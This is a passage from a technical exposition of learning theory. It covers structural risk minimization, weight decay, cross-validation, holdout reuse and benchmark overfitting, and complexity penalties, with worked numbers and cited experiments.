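With 1,000 examples, SRM chooses the smallest class, although its guaranteed risk of 0.509 is no better than guessing. SRM starts choosing the largest class only at some point between one and two million examples.

### The guarantee

The guaranteed risk bounds only the risk of the chosen classifier. The same assumption, that all the penalties hold at once, also gives SRM a guarantee that compares this classifier's risk with that of the best classifier in each class.

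Write c(k) for the penalty of class k and b(k) for the classifier in that class with the lowest expected risk. Let g be the classifier that SRM chooses, and j the class it comes from. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error of every classifier in every class is within that class's penalty of its expected risk. Then, for any class k,

R(g) ≤ Rₙ(g) + c(j) ≤ Rₙ(b(k)) + c(k) ≤ R(b(k)) + 2c(k)

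The outer steps use the penalties for classes j and k. The middle step uses the choice that SRM made: g has the smallest sum of training error and penalty, so its sum can't be larger than that of b(k). The inequality holds for every k, so it holds for the one that makes the right side smallest:

R(g) ≤ the smallest value, over all classes k, of (lowest expected risk in class k + 2c(k))

The penalty c(j) of the winning class no longer appears. SRM picks a large class with a large penalty only when low training error makes up for that penalty, and the comparison with the other classes still holds in that case.

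For a single class, ERM has almost the same guarantee, with twice the penalty added to the lowest risk in that class, but the user has to name the class in advance. In the example, someone who knew that the middle class was best and ran ERM there would give it the whole failure probability, and twice the penalty would be 0.503, compared with 0.504 for SRM. Statisticians call this an oracle inequality, because SRM does nearly as well as if an oracle had revealed the best class. *Structural Risk Minimization for Learning Nonlinear Dynamics* (Stamouli, Chatzipantazis and Pappas, 2023) extends the result from classifiers to models that predict the next state of a physical system. For a structure of K classes, its guarantee differs from the oracle's only by a factor of 2/(K + 1) in the failure probability.

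Nobody can calculate the right side of the oracle inequality, because it contains the lowest expected risk in each class. The guaranteed risk uses only the training errors and the penalties, so it is available as soon as training ends. The oracle inequality is therefore a reason to use SRM, while the guaranteed risk applies to the particular classifier SRM returns.

### More data and later classes

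As the number of examples grows, the penalty for any fixed class k goes to zero, so the risk of SRM's choice eventually comes arbitrarily close to the lowest risk in class k or falls below it. Since this holds for every class, the risk approaches the lowest risk in the whole structure. If the lowest risks of the classes approach the Bayes risk for every distribution, then so does the risk of SRM's choice, a property called universal consistency. ERM lacks this property in general. For example, over the class of all classifiers on an interval, it can memorise the data and never improve.

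For the argument to work, the total failure probability must also shrink. Setting δ = 1/n² adds only 2 ln n inside the bracket, before division by n, so the penalty still goes to zero. *Complexity Regularization and Local Metric Entropy* (2016) proves a version without explicit weights or shares. Its penalty for a class with capacity index W is √(128 W ln(Aen)/n), where A is a constant. This penalty is large enough for the failure probabilities to have a finite sum if the sum of exp(−W/2) over all the classes is finite. That condition holds when the capacity rises by one at each step of the structure.

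Consistency is a weak property, because it puts no limit on how slowly the risk falls. *Understanding Machine Learning* illustrates this with the same memorising learner. The learner fails on a continuous range of inputs, but it is universally consistent if the possible inputs can be listed, even in an infinite list. A large enough training set will then contain nearly every input that is likely to come up. The size needed depends on the distribution, which is unknown.

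SRM's guarantee depends on which class contains the classifier one hopes to match, but not on the distribution of the data. Benedek and Itai introduced the corresponding standard, nonuniform learnability, which is stronger than consistency but weaker than the distribution-free standard for a single class.

| Standard | What the required number of examples may depend on |
|---|---|
| Distribution-free (PAC) learnability | accuracy and confidence |
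| Nonuniform learnability | accuracy, confidence and the classifier to be matched |
| Universal consistency | accuracy, confidence, the classifier to be matched and the distribution |

In the interval example, the guarantee depends heavily on which classifier SRM is compared with. With 10,000 examples, SRM will probably come within 0.19 of the best union of 5 intervals. For the best union of 500, the figure is 1.26, which guarantees nothing. Most of this difference comes from capacity, and very little from not knowing the right class in advance. *Understanding Machine Learning* calculates the effect of not knowing the class for a structure in which class k has VC dimension k. If the class is known, the bound on the number of examples needed to match a classifier that first appears in class k is proportional to k + ln(1/δ). Not knowing the class raises this bound by at most an amount proportional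 to 2 ln(2k), which is about 1.5% for k = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

A set of classifiers is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is the union of a sequence of classes that each have finite VC dimension. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) credits this result to Benedek and Itai, whose original setting assumes noise-free labels. SRM learns every nonuniformly learnable set, including the set of all finite unions of intervals and the set of all polynomial classifiers, which both have infinite VC dimension. No sequence of classes with finite VC dimension covers the set of all possible classifiers on an infinite set of inputs.

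ERM cannot replace SRM here. Sterkenburg proves that ERM fails to learn any class of infinite VC dimension in this nonuniform sense, even when the classifier to be matched is very simple. He takes any classifier f in the class and, for each sample size n, picks 2n points that the class shatters. He draws inputs uniformly from those points and gives each a label that agrees with f with probability 2/3, so f has an expected risk of 1/3. Many points in a sample appear only once, and some of those have a label that disagrees with f. ERM reproduces these labels because the class contains a classifier that fits them all. For every large enough n, its risk then exceeds that of f by at least 1/48 with probability greater than 1/45. Neither bound shrinks as n grows, so no sample size can guarantee a closer match. SRM avoids this failure because a classifier that fits the noise comes from a later class,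 which has a larger penalty.

The same division into simpler classes also works when examples arrive one at a time. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) studies this setting and requires the learner to keep its mistakes within a finite limit that may depend on the true classifier. A learner can do this exactly when the set of candidates is a countable union of classes of finite Littlestone dimension, the counterpart of VC dimension for this setting. The proof uses an SRM-based algorithm that works through the classes one after another.

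The drawback of nonuniform learning is that one cannot know beforehand how many examples to collect, because that depends on where in the structure a good classifier lies. After training, though, the guaranteed risk shows whether the data were sufficient. If it is too high, one can collect more examples or start again with another structure.

### Building a structure

The theory does not supply the structure. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues say in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* that, in practice, each reduction in capacity should raise the training error as little as possible. Vapnik gives three ways to build a structure for a neural network, a classifier that passes its input through layers of simple units whose connections have adjustable weights.

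One way to build a nested sequence of classes is to increase the size of the network. A network with 20 units in a layer can compute every function that a network with 10 can, because the weights of the extra units can be set to zero. Another way is to fix the architecture and limit the weights. Each class then contains only the networks whose squared weights add up to no more than some bound, and the bound rises from class to class.

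The remaining method smooths the input images by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Heavy smoothing blurs fine detail, so the network can no longer easily use it to tell images apart. Less smoothing gives the later classes of the structure.

### From a norm limit to weight decay

The limit on the weights leads to a method that programmers use routinely. Let E(w) be the average training loss of a network with weights w, and ‖w‖² the sum of their squares. To train within one class of the structure is to minimise E(w) subject to ‖w‖² ≤ C. It is usually easier to drop the limit and minimise

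E(w) + γ‖w‖²

for some positive constant γ. Suppose w* minimises this sum. Any other weights w then satisfy

E(w) ≥ E(w*) + γ(‖w*‖² − ‖w‖²)

If ‖w‖² is no larger than ‖w*‖², the last term is not negative, so E(w) is at least E(w*). So w* has the lowest training loss of all the weights within the limit C = ‖w*‖², which makes it the ERM solution for that class. A larger γ corresponds to a tighter limit. When the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), the converse also holds, and each limit that restricts the weights has its own γ. *Statistical Complexity of Quantum Learning* (2023) presents SRM in this form, with a constant for each class and a further search over the classes.

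The name "weight decay" comes from the extra term's effect on the weights during training. An ordinary training step of size s moves the weights in the direction that reduces E fastest. With the extra term, each step also multiplies the weights by 1 − 2sγ, so they shrink towards zero unless the change that reduces E offsets the shrinkage.

Weight decay keeps the weights of a linear rule small, but it does not lower the VC dimension. Halving all the weights, including the constant, does not change the sign of the rule's sum, so the rule gives the same labels. Every limit on the norm of the weights therefore allows every linear rule. The limit still has an effect because training minimises a smoother loss than the number of errors, such as squared error, which depends on the size of the weights. A guarantee based on a norm limit requires a measure of capacity that takes scale into account,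 such as one based on margins.

### Calculated penalties and tuned constants

SRM is a form of regularisation because it adds a term to the training loss to discourage complicated classifiers. Most regularisation is not SRM in the strict sense, because in SRM the size of the penalty comes from a theorem. Once the user supplies a structure and a failure probability, SRM uses the training data to choose the classifier, without setting any examples aside. The minimised sum of training loss and penalty is also a bound on the expected risk.

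Weight decay uses the same structure as SRM but a different procedure to choose the class. Practitioners usually try several values of γ and keep the one whose classifier does best on held-out examples. This choice does not use the theorem. E(w) + γ‖w‖² is not a bound, and the evidence that the chosen classifier will do well comes entirely from the held-out examples.

This second procedure is more common. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) calls SRM a cornerstone of the theory but adds that people rarely use it in applications, where validation on separate data is often preferable. The example above suggests why, since a penalty of 0.252 for a classifier with a training error of 0.05 is a poor guide to its actual risk, and a moderate change in the constants is enough to select another class.

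### The digit experiments of 1991

Guyon and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories tested whether the guaranteed risk reaches its minimum where the true risk is lowest. They used 1,200 black-and-white images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels, with 600 for training and 600 for testing. They trained linear classifiers by minimising squared error. Each classifier had 257 weights, one for each of the 256 pixels and one for a constant, so its nominal VC dimension was also 257.

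To apply the penalty formula they needed a capacity for each value of γ, and since a norm limit leaves the VC dimension unchanged, they defined an effective one. The squared error depends strongly on the weights in some directions and weakly in others. Suppose that in direction i the error rises as λᵢ(v − v₀)², where v₀ is the best value without weight decay. Adding γv² moves the minimum to

v = v₀ · λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ)

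If λᵢ is much larger than γ, the weight hardly changes. If it is much smaller, the weight almost vanishes, as if someone had removed it from the classifier. Removing weights outright would lower the VC dimension by one for each, so Guyon and colleagues counted each direction by the fraction that survives:

effective capacity = sum over all directions of λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ)

They introduced this formula by analogy and did not prove that the VC inequality holds with it. They did find that it agreed well with an experimental measure of capacity, which is based on how large the difference between a classifier's errors on two halves of the data can be made.

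As the weight decay γ increased, the effective capacity fell and the training error rose. The test error first fell and then rose. At its minimum, the test error was half what it had been with almost no weight decay, and the effective capacity was about a third of the nominal value. Smoothing the images lowered the test error further.

| Smoothing | Weight decay | Test error, linear | Test error, second-order |
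|---|---|---|---|
| any amount | almost none | 12.7% | 3.3% |
| none | best value | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| light | best value | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| moderate | best value | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| heavy | best value | 4.3% | 1.3% |

Without weight decay, smoothing had no effect. This kind of smoothing is reversible, so a linear classifier can adjust its weights to produce exactly the same labels as before. But that requires large weights in the directions that carry fine detail, and weight decay suppresses large weights.

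The second-order classifiers also used products of pairs of pixels, which raised the number of weights to 66,049. That many weights with only 600 training examples would suggest severe overfitting, but at the best settings the effective capacity was just 196, and the test error fell to 0.8%. Guyon and colleagues concluded that a capacity calculated from the architecture alone is much too high, because the input data and the training method also limit what a classifier can fit.

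The large differences in the table are convincing. The fall from 12.7% to 6.3%, for example, means 38 fewer errors on 600 test images. But light and heavy smoothing of the linear classifier differ by only four errors, and the best and worst smoothed second-order classifiers by three, which is too few to be convincing. The experimenters also used the same test images to choose the best settings and to report the error, which makes the reported figures slightly too low. They acknowledged that a reliable estimate would need another test set.

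The guaranteed risk reached its minimum at the same value of γ as the test error, which is the important result for SRM. A user could therefore have set γ from the training data alone and kept the test images for an independent estimate of the error. The graph shows the guaranteed risk on a different scale because the original curve would not have fitted. Rescaling does not move the minimum, so the experiment tested only the location of the minimum. As an estimate of the error, the guaranteed risk would have been far too high. With 600 examples and an effective capacity of 86, a third of the nominal value, Vapnik's formula gives a penalty of about 0.73, more than ten times the test error of 6.3%. For the second-order classifier with capacity 196, the penalty is about 0.96, although the actual error was under 1%.

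A bound can rank classes correctly even when it is useless as an estimate. Stamouli and colleagues report the same pattern more than thirty years later for models of nonlinear physical systems, using structures built from norm limits. Their bounds were too loose to estimate the prediction error, but they rose and fell with it from class to class. No theorem guarantees this agreement. It requires the looseness to be similar enough across the classes compared, which may not be true of every structure.

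### The zip-code results

Vapnik's 1991 paper reports a larger set of results on digits from the US postal service. The data had 9,709 training examples and 2,007 test examples, and people misread about 2.5% of the digits. A five-layer neural network trained by plain ERM had an error of 5.1%. The same network reached 4.1% with a special form of weight decay and 3.95% with smoothed inputs.

The best result, 3.3%, came from a local version of SRM, which trains a separate classifier for each new input, using only the training examples near that input. The procedure has to choose the size of the neighbourhood as well as the class of classifiers. A larger neighbourhood contains more examples, which reduces the penalty, but a simple classifier fits them less well. The nearest-neighbours method is a special case, with a neighbourhood fixed in advance and a class of only two classifiers, "always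 yes" and "always no".

The improvement from 5.1% to 3.3% on 2,007 test images is a drop from about 102 errors to 66. Vapnik attributed it to the new principle, arguing that minor changes to the algorithms could not have produced gains of this size. The results support limiting capacity in general. They are weaker evidence for SRM in the strict sense, because he gave no guaranteed risks for these networks and judged them only by their error on the test images.

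## Estimating expected risk from held-out examples

Vapnik tested his networks for recognising postal digits on 2,007 images that were not used in training. The error rate on such images is a held-out estimate, meaning the empirical risk of a classifier on examples that were not used to choose it.

However a classifier was trained, it is fixed once training ends. If the held-out examples are independent of the training examples, they are also independent of the classifier. Hoeffding's inequality then applies again, as it would to a classifier chosen without looking at any data, with n now the number of held-out examples.

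Take the three classes of interval unions from the SRM example, with VC dimensions 10, 100 and 1,000, and 10,000 labelled examples. Set 2,000 examples aside and run ERM in each class on the other 8,000. This gives three candidates, and the union bound over them gives a margin of

ε = √( (ln 3 + ln(2/0.05)) / (2 × 2,000) ) ≈ 0.035

With 95% confidence, all three held-out estimates are within 0.035 of the expected risks. The VC dimensions don't appear in the calculation, because we evaluated only three classifiers on the held-out examples, however many ERM searched through during training. With a thousand candidates the margin would be 0.051, and with a million it would be 0.066. If we select the candidate with the lowest held-out error, its expected risk is at most 0.07 above that of the best of the three, by the same argument as for ERM in a finite class.

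Even this margin is wider than necessary for a good classifier, because Hoeffding's inequality must also hold for risks near one half. If a fixed classifier makes 100 mistakes on 2,000 held-out examples, its estimated risk has a standard error of about 0.005, so the usual normal approximation puts its risk at roughly 0.05 ± 0.01.

### How much to hold out

The price is that 2,000 examples are no longer available for training. Kearns, in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, analysed this trade-off for nested classes like those of SRM. His main worked case has inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with true labels that alternate over s segments of equal width. For m examples, of which a fraction γ is held out, a simplified form of his bound on the risk of the selected classifier is

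√( s / ((1 − γ)m) ) + √( ln m / (γm) )

The left term is the estimation error from training on the reduced sample, and the right term is the cost of selecting on a finite held-out set. The sum is smallest when γ/(1 − γ) equals the cube root of (ln m)/s. With 10,000 examples this gives:

| Segments (s) | Best share to hold out | Bound at the best share | Bound with 20% held out |
|---|---|---|---|
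| 10 | 49% | 0.088 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 31% | 0.175 | 0.180 |
| 1,000 | 17% | 0.421 | 0.421 |

A complicated target needs more of the data for training, and the share held out then matters more. With 1,000 segments, holding out half the data would raise the bound to 0.490. Kearns concludes that a single fixed share can still work nearly optimally over a wide range of problems, and holding out a fifth does so here. His argument treats an upper bound as if it were the actual risk, so it is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

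Once they have selected a class, many practitioners retrain on all 10,000 examples so that the held-out ones also contribute to training. This usually improves the classifier, but the bound of 0.035 applies only to the original classifier.

### Validation sets and test sets

The training set is used to fit a classifier within each class, the validation set to select among the fitted classifiers, and the test set to assess the one selected. A set already used for one of these steps gives a biased estimate of risk when reused for a later one.

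Suppose three candidates all have an expected risk of 0.10 and make their errors independently. On 2,000 validation examples, each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.0067, and the lowest of the three estimates is 0.094 on average. With 1,000 such candidates, the lowest is 0.078 on average. Choosing the candidate with the lowest estimate does no harm here, since all the candidates are equally good, but that estimate is too low for the same reason that ERM's training error is. The bias is smaller than in training only because validation usually involves far fewer classifiers. It is smaller still when the candidates make similar errors.

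The margin of 0.035 already allows for choosing among three candidates, so the bound is valid without a third set for testing. A test set is still useful because its estimate is unbiased. The chosen candidate's score on 2,000 fresh examples would average 0.10, with a margin of 0.030.

Comparing many candidates on validation data can also lead to a worse classifier, when one scores well by luck and is chosen over a better one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined earlier studies of hyperparameter tuning, the search for good settings of a learning method, such as the strength of weight decay. It found no such loss in about 60% of the tuning runs.

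### Cross-validation

With only 90 labelled examples, holding out 18 gives a margin of 0.32, which is too wide to be of much use, and leaves only 72 for training, which makes the classifier worse. Cross-validation makes better use of the same data. In k-fold cross-validation, the user divides the examples at random into k equal parts, or folds, trains on all but one fold, and measures the error on the fold left out. The user repeats this until each fold has been left out once, and the estimate is the average of the k error rates. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case in which every fold contains a single example, so n examples require n rounds of training. After cross-validation, the user normally trains a final classifier on all the data and reports the average as its estimated risk.

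In k-fold cross-validation, each of the k classifiers trains on fewer examples than the final one, so the average of their error rates tends to be slightly higher than the final classifier's risk. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a linear classifier with 100 examples and 20 features. Its risk averaged 28.7%, while the ten-fold cross-validation estimate averaged 30.4%.

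They also examined which risk cross-validation estimates. A user wants the risk of the final classifier, trained on the data at hand, but for linear regression by least squares with normally distributed noise, cross-validation is provably closer to the average risk of the models that the same method would produce from other training sets of the same size.

The proof uses the fact that, for given inputs, the fitted model's coefficients are independent of its residuals, the amounts by which it misses the training labels. The model's risk depends only on the coefficients. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, because adding a linear function of the features to every label shifts the predictions by the same function and leaves all the fold errors unchanged. The estimate therefore does not rise when the noise happens to produce an unusually bad model. An estimate computed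 from a second data set, with the same inputs but fresh labels, would be just as good a guide to the first model's risk.

This result covers only least squares. In simulations of logistic regression, a standard linear method for classification, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the estimate and the risk of the actual classifier. The distinction matters less as the sample grows if the number of features stays fixed. The distinction also applies to a single split when the user retrains on all the data, but Hoeffding's guarantee applies directly to a classifier that is not changed after testing.

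Confidence intervals are a more serious problem. The naive method divides the standard deviation of the n individual errors by √n, which wrongly assumes that the errors are independent. They are dependent because each example is used for testing once and for training k − 1 times. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered, intervals designed to miss the true risk 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals should have been about 1.6 times as wide.

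A single run of cross-validation cannot supply the correction, because Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that one run cannot give an unbiased estimate of the variance. Bates and colleagues instead set one fold aside, cross-validate on the rest, and compare the result with the error on the held-out fold. Repeating this over many random splits shows how far off cross-validation estimates typically are. In a close variant of the same simulation, the miss rate fell from 28% to 13%, and the intervals became about 1.5 times as wide.

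A cruder method makes no assumption about how the folds depend on one another. *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* relies on each validation fold being independent of its own training sample, even though the training samples overlap. With 10,000 examples and ten folds, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each fold and taking a union bound gives a margin of 0.055 for the average risk of the ten classifiers.

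### How reuse overfits a test set

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Researchers who share a public benchmark cannot do this, because they see each model's score and use it to design the next one. The union bound covers any number of models chosen in advance, but here the choice of models depends on the test set.

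Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how much damage this can do. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 features of random noise and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. They split the examples equally into a training set and a holdout set. They then kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least 1/√n, or 0.01, in each. A classifier that took a majority vote of the 500 remaining features with the strongest training correlations scored over 63% on the holdout set.

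Each check introduced only a small error, since a feature that passes has an average holdout correlation of about 0.015, which is small enough to be chance. But the vote adds up 500 of these correlations, which total about 7.6, and its random variation is about √500, or 22. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive 63% of the time. The analyst had copied a little of the holdout set's noise into the classifier with each check, then tested the classifier on the same noise.

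The simplest remedy is fresh data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests that organisers of repeated challenges keep several test sets and use each one only as a validation set after its round.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues offer a way to keep using the same holdout set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout examples. The analyst can study the training set freely, and submits each quantity to be checked, such as a classifier's accuracy, to the algorithm. It then works as follows:

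1. Compute the quantity on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, return the training value.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout value with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

An analyst who is not overfitting learns only that the training value was about right. The analyst learns substantially more about the holdout set only when its value disagrees with the training value, and the noise then hides the influence of any single example. This is a form of differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data that Cynthia Dwork and three other researchers defined in 2006. It keeps the analyst from learning the peculiarities of the holdout set and building them into a classifier.

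Thresholdout's guarantee holds even if the number of queries grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few queries overfit. In the noise experiment, its estimate was accurate to within its threshold of 0.04. In a second experiment, with 20 weakly informative features, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The constants in the theorem make it impractical. For 1,000 queries, an accuracy of 0.05, 95% confidence and a budget of ten, it requires about 69 million holdout examples. If the analyst fixed all 1,000 queries in advance, about 2,100 examples would be enough. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiments than the proof requires, and say that the theoretical values are not meant for direct use.

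### Evidence from image benchmarks and competitions

Adaptive reuse can ruin a test set, though the evidence so far mostly suggests that it usually does not. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. They drew 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small pictures, and 10,000 for the larger ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

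Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 lower for ImageNet. Random sampling explains only about one point of this. Later models lost the least accuracy, although they came after more rounds of tuning and should have lost the most if researchers had overfitted the old test sets. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older one fell from 93.5% to 85.2%. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot rule out overfitting that contributed equally to every model's drop.

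Competitions on the website Kaggle provide a cleaner test. The organisers usually split the test data at random into a public part, which determines the scores competitors see, and a private part, which determines the winner. Both parts then come from the same distribution, so a systematic gap between the two scores points to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared these scores across 120 competitions, one of which had over 35,000 submissions.

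Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of substantial overfitting. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, the typical gap between public and private scores was about one percentage point at most. The gap was sometimes larger than chance would explain, but in one of these competitions the private scores were higher. The large gaps elsewhere probably had other causes, such as a non-random split or a public test set of 90 examples. One data set had about 4,000 test examples from only seven people, so it held much less information than 4,000 independent examples would. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting.

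One explanation for these results is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best score. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in 2015 that a leaderboard that reports only such improvements reveals little about its test set. Another explanation is that successful models are simple to describe. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do machine learning research, discusses Arora and Zhang's proposal to count the information needed to describe a model to an expert who has learned nothing from the test set. If 100 bits are enough, the model is one of at most 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and the union bound gives a margin of 0.060 with 10,000 test examples, regardless of how the researcher found the model.

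### Evidence from language models

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of choosing hyperparameters by their test accuracy. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, three of them language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings and compared the test accuracy of the setting that did best on the test set with that of the setting that did best on a validation set.

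Tuning on the test set inflated average accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.20 to 2.81 points on the language tasks, which had smaller test sets. When all models had this advantage, the top-ranked model stayed the same on every benchmark, and only two pairs of near-equal models changed places. When only one model at a time had it, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival. A bias shared by all models therefore distorts a comparison much less than an unequal one. Fregonara and colleagues tested only random search, which does not learn from earlier scores, so the experiment gives little evidence about methods that do.

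In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied a riskier case. Language-model benchmarks often report scores on many tasks, and users can weight the tasks differently, so which submission is best depends on the weights. With a fixed number of tasks, the test-set size needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. For a million submissions, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

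They then attacked four real benchmarks, with between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions each. Every submission sent each question to one of two language models at random, and the attacker used the leaderboard's feedback to combine the submissions by majority vote. In one version, the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. In the other, it showed a submission's score on every task unless an earlier submission dominated it.

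| Average over four benchmarks | Overall records only | Task-by-task feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and held-out score (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones | 49% | 95% |

On one of the benchmarks, HELM Lite, the rate of false winners rose from under 1% to 99%. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem. But the good record of single-score leaderboards is weak evidence that benchmarks publishing much more information are also reliable.

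Contamination is a different failure, in which test questions end up in the training data. It can happen even if no one uses test results to choose or adjust the model. If a model's true error rate is 30% but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, its measured error is 24%. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 38.2% of them reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that the questions were in a model's training data. The figure does not measure how much this reuse affects scores.

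### A change in the distribution

A random split draws the training and test examples from the same source, so the test error does not estimate the risk after that source changes, even if the test examples were never used to train or choose the model.

The ImageNet replication shows that even a small change in how test images are selected can matter. Recht and colleagues built three new test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed in selection frequency, the share of paid workers who picked an image as an example of its category.

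| Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice among the three changed accuracy by about 14 points, far more than the sampling error of about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were probably slightly harder than the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the replication method. After they remeasured the selection frequencies and corrected for a statistical bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

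More held-out examples from the old source do not help with such a change. Suppose a classifier has a risk of 0.05 on the old distribution, and a tenth of new cases come from a source where it is wrong half the time. Its risk becomes 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095, but an old test set of any size will still give an estimate of about 0.05. Measuring the new risk requires labelled examples from the new mixture, and 2,000 of them would again give a margin of 0.030.

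## Complexity penalties computed from the data, and how they compare with held-out selection

Holding out 2,000 of 10,000 examples leaves 8,000 for training, whereas a complexity penalty lets us train on all 10,000. But the VC penalty is usually far too large. For the union of 50 intervals that SRM chose earlier, it added 0.25 to a training error of 0.05. Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, calls such penalties conservative because they must hold for every distribution, and expects a penalty calculated from the training data to do better on any particular distribution. The training examples are drawn from the same distribution on which the risk is measured, so they contain information about how much a class can overfit on it.

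The most direct change is to count labelings on the actual training inputs, instead of taking the largest count over all possible inputs. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, prove that if a class produces S labelings of the n training inputs, the penalty can be

√( (12 ln S + ln 4) / n )

This is valid because ln S varies little from one sample to the next, so a single sample estimates its average well. However, S is hard to calculate for most classes, and so is the empirical VC dimension, the size of the largest set of training inputs that the class shatters.

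### Refitting with half the labels flipped

The same paper proposes a penalty that needs no counting. To compute it, one splits the training set into two halves and, for each classifier in the class, subtracts its error on the second half from its error on the first. The largest difference is the maximal discrepancy of the class. Both halves come from the same distribution, so any large difference is due to chance, and a class that contains a classifier with a large difference can overfit.

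We can find this classifier with ordinary training. Flip every label in the first half, leave the second half alone, and run ERM on the result. A classifier does well on the modified data by being wrong about the original first half and right about the second. If its errors on the original halves are E₁ and E₂, its error on the modified data is

e = (1 − E₁ + E₂) / 2

so the maximal discrepancy is 1 − 2e, where e is the lowest error that ERM reaches. If the class fits the modified labels perfectly, the discrepancy is 1 and the bound is useless. If ERM still gets half of them wrong, the discrepancy is 0.

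The proof uses a ghost sample of n further examples, as the VC inequality does. When a classifier overfits, its error on the ghost sample exceeds its training error. The gap between these errors is a sum over n pairs of examples, which we can split into two halves. Choosing the classifier with the largest gap separately for each half cannot reduce the total, and each half compares two samples of n/2 examples, just as the maximal discrepancy does. The average discrepancy is therefore at least as large as the average largest gap. Changing one example moves the discrepancy by at most 2/n, which keeps any single measurement near the average. With 10,000 examples, the expected risk is below the training error plus the discrepancy plus 0.064, with 95% confidence.

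Guyon and colleagues had checked their effective capacity for digit classifiers against a measure of this kind. That approach estimates a VC dimension from discrepancies at many sample sizes, then puts it into the VC formula. Bartlett and colleagues instead use the discrepancy itself as the penalty.

Exact ERM is often too slow, so programmers use approximate methods. If such a method in effect searches only part of the class, and the refitting uses the same method, the penalty measures the overfitting possible in that part. The guarantee still holds, and the penalty is smaller than for the full class.

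### Fitting random labels

A single split into halves depends on luck. To average the luck out, toss a coin for each training example, flip its label if the coin lands heads, and refit. Repeat this many times and let ē be the average of the lowest errors. The penalty is 1 − 2ē. A label flipped with probability one half is random whatever it was before, so this penalty measures how well the class can fit pure noise. It is called the Rademacher complexity of the class, after the name for random variables that equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. (Some definitions differ by a factor of two.)

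With the 1,000 coin-flippers and 100 examples, the best classifier fits random labels with an error of about 0.34, the same as on the original labels. The penalty is therefore 0.32, and adding it to the best classifier's training error gives 0.66. The true risk is 0.5, so the penalty is about twice as large as it needs to be, and larger than the union bound's margin of 0.230. The random-label penalty does better when classifiers resemble one another. If the 1,000 classifiers were near-copies of a single coin-flipper, this penalty would fall almost to zero, while the union bound would not change.

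The next table compares penalties for the class of unions of at most 50 intervals, which has VC dimension 100, with 10,000 examples. In one column the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in the other they take only ten equally common values. The figures leave out the allowance for the failure probability, which would add about 0.04 to the last row at 95% confidence.

| Penalty | Inputs spread evenly | Inputs at ten values |
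|---|---|---|
| Vapnik's formula | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Labelings counted on the sample | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Fit to random labels | 0.19 | 0.03 |

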